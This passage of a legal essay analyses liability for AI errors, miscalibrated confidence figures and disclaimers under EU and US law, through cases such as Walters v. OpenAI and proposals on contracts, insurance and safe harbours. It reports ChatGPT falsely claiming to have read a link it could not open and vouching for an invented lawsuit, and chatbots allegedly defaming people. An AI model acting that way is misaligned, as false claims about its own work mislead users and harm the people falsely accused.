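Maria, the applicant with eight months of credit history, would normally get no compensation under the directive if a lender's system wrongly gave her a 10% chance of default and she lost the loan. Her loss would be purely financial, with no injury and no damage to her property or data. The recitals state that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive. This applies whatever confidence the system logged and however badly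 calibrated it was.

Maria might have a claim if the refusal caused a medically recognised psychological illness, but it would be very difficult to show that the system was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the illness. Her better options are claims under other laws, which the directive leaves intact. The GDPR, for example, allows compensation for financial loss caused by a company's breach of its rules, but Maria would have to prove the breach without the directive's presumptions.

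The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 together with the new product liability rules, would have helped with claims of this kind. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage caused by AI systems. National law would still have decided which losses count, so the directive could have covered a refused loan in countries that compensate for pure economic loss.

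Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, in some cases before the claimant sued. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the defendant's duty of care. If the claimant proved fault, and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that it did. Maria could have asked for the lender's calibration results for people with short credit histories, and Anna could have used the same rules against the hospital. Both would still have had to show that someone was at fault, or that the court should presume fault.

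The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Companies that break the AI Act can be fined, but the Act does not give someone in Maria's position a right to compensation.

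## US liability law: negligence, warnings and contract terms

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's product liability directive. Courts mostly decide who pays for an AI system's error by applying state law on negligence, defective products, defamation and contracts. They have only begun to consider how much a system's own warnings should count. In an early ruling, Walters v. OpenAI, the court gave those warnings considerable weight.

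### What ChatGPT told a journalist

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link, which that version of ChatGPT could not open. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the chat log to describe what happened next:

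1. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read or retrieve documents.
2. Riehl entered the link again. ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document and described an embezzlement case that did not exist.
3. Riehl asked whether it could read the link. It answered yes and named the radio host Mark Walters as the defendant.
4. Riehl asked for news reports. ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that it had no information about any.
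5. Riehl challenged the summary. ChatGPT replied that the document appeared to be "a genuine legal complaint".

None of these replies contained a probability, but each gave Riehl some indication of how far to trust the answer. ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link was true, but its claim to have read the document was false. OpenAI also gave general warnings in its terms of use, which mentioned incorrect output, and in a line below the text box, which said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

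Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the order, shows how the court used the various facts:

| Fact | How the court used it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies about internet access and its knowledge cutoff | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact |
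| OpenAI's general disclaimers | The same, and also evidence that OpenAI was not negligent |
| Riehl's own knowledge of the lawsuit | He knew the output was false |
| Expert evidence on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors | OpenAI was not negligent, and Walters offered no evidence of a standard it had failed to meet |
| Walters's admission that he suffered no harm | He could not recover damages |

The summary does not mention ChatGPT's false assurances, which could have misled someone who knew less. Even Riehl testified that he suspected for a time that ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. The next day, he and Walters entered the same words again and could not reproduce the error, so without the log a court would have had little evidence of it.

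### General disclaimers and warnings about one answer

Like a confidence figure that never varies, OpenAI's on-screen warning applied equally to right and wrong answers, so it did not help users decide which ones to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 30 are wrong. If it flags 50 answers as doubtful and 18 of those are wrong, a user can find 60% of the errors by checking only the flagged 5% of answers.

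A court could reasonably treat a flag on the answer that caused the harm differently from a general disclaimer. The flag is good evidence that the user had a reason to check that answer, while the disclaimer shows only that the user should have known errors were possible. A confidence figure can also undermine the disclaimer. A provider that displayed "99.5% confident" beside a false accusation would struggle to argue that no reasonable reader could have believed the accusation. The Georgia court did not have to consider this, because ChatGPT gave Riehl no such figure.

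Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, argued that the disclaimers should count against OpenAI because they proved the company knew its product produced falsehoods. He compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. The argument failed. The court treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statements were false or probably false.

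OpenAI argued that none of its employees knew about the output before Riehl saw it. By that reasoning, a low confidence figure in a log that nobody read would not prove malice. It could still count against the provider in an ordinary negligence case, as a hidden 55% figure could in Anna's case.

Law professor Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, this kind of litigation is over. He also thinks the case was too weak to teach much about stronger ones. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that disclaimers will count for as much once people trust AI more. Better accuracy could therefore weaken a provider's defence, because users would have better reasons to rely on each answer.

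### Cases that may limit the ruling

In July 2026, a Delaware court declined to follow the Georgia ruling and refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made 22 false statements about him, including invented criminal convictions, after he had complained to the company. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) found the Georgia case "inapposite" because that court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statements. Google relied on its disclaimers, but the judge deferred that question because the court did not yet know their wording or who had seen them.

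Starbuck's complaint also relies on the AI's alleged statements that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe these statements while accusing the AI of routinely making things up. Adams let the allegations stand because a claim only has to be possible at this stage, but did not find them true. A chatbot usually can't see other people's conversations, so the number may well be invented. Google's records would be much better evidence, and the AI's alleged statements give Starbuck a reason to ask for them.

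Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, claims the kind of harm that Walters lacked. It alleges that Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers then cancelled contracts, and the company wants more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026, a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had missed a deadline. That ruling leaves open whether a disclaimer would protect Google when customers actually rely on a false statement.

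PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a German court issued an injunction against Google in May 2026 over false claims about two publishers. According to ASIS International, the court found that a notice telling users to verify the information was insufficient, and Google said it would appeal.

Warnings can also disappear during use. In Winters v. OpenAI, filed in California in July 2026, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's health advice contributed to a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports his claim that the chatbot first told him to see a doctor but dropped this advice in later conversations. If that is true, he could argue that he took the missing warning as a sign of greater confidence. An auditor who tests only the first reply would miss the change.

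Winters is suing partly under product liability law, which doesn't require a false statement about anyone's reputation. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The National Law Review reports that a California court grouped twelve such cases against OpenAI in February 2026. These plaintiffs can argue that a warning does not excuse a dangerous design, which many US courts accept when a reasonable safer design was available.

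### When human review is worth its cost

Negligence law asks whether someone took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. If a precaution costs B and would prevent a loss L that has probability P, failing to take it is negligent when

B < P × L.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to check contracts. An error costs $50,000 and having a person review an answer costs $500, so review pays whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. At a stated confidence of 99.5%, the expected loss is $250, so review looks unnecessary. If such answers are right only 97% of the time, the expected loss is $1,500, three times the cost of review. Even a reviewer who caught 80% of errors would prevent an average loss of $1,200 per answer.

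Over 10,000 unreviewed answers, the errors would cost the company $15 million. Reviewing all the answers would cost $5 million, so the misleading figure would cost the company $10 million if the reviewer caught every error. The provider could have found the problem by testing 500 cases. A system that was 99.5% accurate would make two or three errors on them, while this one would make about 15. At $500 per case, the test would cost $250,000. By Hand's comparison, the provider was careless not to run it, and the company acted reasonably on the information it had.

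This claim avoids an objection that helped defeat Walters. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make errors, and the court replied that under that standard no developer could operate a language model, however careful it was. A provider can correct a misleading confidence figure, such as 99.5% for answers that are right 97% of the time, without eliminating errors.

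Responsibility for an unreviewed error might then divide as follows:

| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | What the user knew | Who was probably careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99.5% | Only the figure | Neither, so the loss stays with the user |
| 99.5% | 97% | Only the figure | The provider |
| 99.5% | 97% | Its own records showed errors in 3% of answers | Both |
| 97% | 97% | Only the figure | The user |

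After 1,000 answers, a company that had expected five errors would have had about 30, far too many to be chance. If it noticed them and still skipped review, it would share the blame for later losses. Most states reduce a claimant's compensation by their share of the fault, so if a jury put 30% of the blame for a $50,000 error on the company, it would receive $35,000. In many states it would receive nothing if it was mostly to blame, and in a few states any fault can defeat the claim.

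When the loss is purely financial, ordinary negligence law often gives no claim. The company might instead sue for negligent misrepresentation, which many states allow when a business carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business decisions. The company would have to show that it was justified in relying on the figure, and a disclaimer would make that harder. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports a related dispute that began in July 2026, when a business owner accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice.

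### Why courts rarely calculate

Juries usually don't multiply probabilities by losses when they decide what a reasonable person would have done. The figures are often unavailable, and the parties may dispute any that exist. A company can estimate the cost of a bad contract fairly well, but there is no agreed dollar value for the harm from a missed cancer.

Courts often look at what others in the same business do, but custom is not always decisive. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for lacking working radios that would have received storm warnings, even though most of the industry did not supply such radios. Professional practice traditionally carries more weight in medical cases. Custom also mattered a great deal in Walters, because the court measured OpenAI against a reasonable publisher in its position and the plaintiff had no evidence of what such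 a publisher would do.

Goldman objects that OpenAI, because of its size, essentially sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to. If few providers test their confidence figures, one that doesn't can defend itself by pointing out that most of its competitors don't either. Even a voluntary outside standard for calibration tests would give claimants something else to compare the provider with.

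### Promises in a contract

A buyer can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing with the provider on the standards the confidence figures must meet. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes three promises to health systems that buy AI: the system's probabilities should match outcomes, it should perform consistently across relevant patient groups, and it should report more uncertainty when cases differ from its training data.

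To support the reliability promise, the vendor supplies accuracy figures, a calibration error and a reliability diagram. The health system's governance staff and clinical safety officer check them every year, and again after an update or a change in the mix of patients. The vendor breaches the promise if the results become materially worse than those it validated at deployment. The health system can then investigate the cause, have the model recalibrated or retrained, or suspend its use.

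Kelly describes this as a professional and governance agreement that does not define legal liability, so a hospital that wants compensation would have to add it to the contract. Measuring breach against earlier results also favours a vendor whose system is poorly calibrated at deployment. If the calibration error was 0.15 at deployment and stayed at 0.15, the vendor would have kept the promise. One of Kelly's suggested tests for breach is a statistically significant rise in the error. In a very large sample, even a trivial rise could meet that test, and in a small one the test could miss a serious rise.

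A fixed limit would be clearer. In the contract-checking example, the provider could promise that no more than 1% of answers with a stated confidence of 99.5% will be wrong. Each year, an independent reviewer would check a random sample of 500 of these answers, and ten or more errors would count as a breach.

| True error rate | Chance of failing the yearly test |
|---|---|
| 1% (exactly at the limit) | 3% |
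| 1.5% | 22% |
| 3% | 93% |

The test would reliably catch a system that is wrong 3% of the time but would usually pass one that is wrong 1.5% of the time. The buyer could pay for a larger sample or accept more false alarms.

The contract should also specify who enters the questions. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a randomised Oxford Internet Institute study with more than 1,200 participants. Chatbots correctly diagnosed 94% of cases when researchers gave them the full clinical details, but ordinary users with a chatbot's help chose the right course of action less than half the time, partly because they left out symptoms. Although diagnosis and choosing what to do are different tasks, a vendor could keep a promise in laboratory tests while its customers got much worse results.

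US contract law normally tries to put the buyer in the position it would have been in if the seller had kept its promise. If the error rate were 3% instead of the promised maximum of 1%, 10,000 unreviewed answers would contain at least 200 extra errors, costing $10 million. Few vendors would accept that risk, and software contracts commonly limit compensation to the fees paid. A more realistic remedy would make the vendor pay for human review until the system passes a new test. At 10,000 answers a year, the review would cost about $417,000 a month, which would give the vendor a strong incentive to correct the figures quickly.

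ArentFox Schiff advises health organisations to set accuracy thresholds and criteria for withdrawing a system, and to negotiate compensation from vendors for AI errors. These contract terms bind only the parties, so an injured patient can still sue the hospital, which may then try to recover the money from the vendor.

### Insurance for measured performance

Since 2018, Munich Re has insured AI providers' performance guarantees under the name aiSure. A provider promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the system falls short. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay when a model's performance declines, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making ordinary businesses pay for their chatbots' mistakes,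 so insurance against errors is becoming more relevant to them.

An insurer has a financial reason to test confidence figures. In the contract-checking example, an insurer that believed the 99.5% figure would expect $2.5 million in losses from 10,000 unreviewed answers, but would face $15 million. It could charge less for a system that had passed a calibration test, which would reward providers for accurate figures without any new law. The insurer would have to limit its exposure to any single model, because one faulty update could cause errors for every customer using that model at once. Insured providers might take less care, so a policy would probably make them pay part of each loss.

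### A safe harbour for tested figures

Legislators could go further and create a safe harbour, a rule that protects providers from some claims if their confidence reports pass an independent test. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a related protection in the RISE Act. It would shield AI developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, as long as the developers publish certain technical information. She argued that predictable standards would encourage safer development. The bill relies on this disclosure and does not require a calibration test.

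In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, protects manufacturers from many state-law claims about a device's safety. Justice Scalia argued for the majority that juries see the injured patient but not the patients whom the device helped. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to take away injured patients' right to compensation. The FDA authorises most AI devices because they are equivalent to existing ones, and devices authorised this way generally don't get this protection.

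Scalia's argument is partly persuasive for confidence reports. A jury that sees one harmful answer marked 99.5% does not see the 199 correct answers with the same mark, and independent test results would show how often such answers are right. A safe harbour would also give providers a reason to keep and test their confidence figures, while ordinary liability can tempt them to discard evidence that might be used against them.

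Ginsburg's objection applies equally here, because a system can pass a test and still be unsafe to rely on. The system in the example, with an error rate of 1.5%, would usually pass the yearly test, even though the expected loss of $750 per answer would justify a $500 review. Full immunity would leave users with losses caused by a misleading figure. Goldman's concern about industry standards is also relevant, because large companies could influence the test and pay for it more easily than small ones.

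A narrower rule would be easier to defend. If a provider passed testing, the court would presume that its confidence figures were not misleading, but only for the version and the kinds of cases tested. A claimant could overcome the presumption with results from similar cases, and the provider would have to disclose the data needed to produce those results. The rule would not protect a provider that broke a contractual promise or ignored later evidence of errors, and the presumption would end when an update changed the model.
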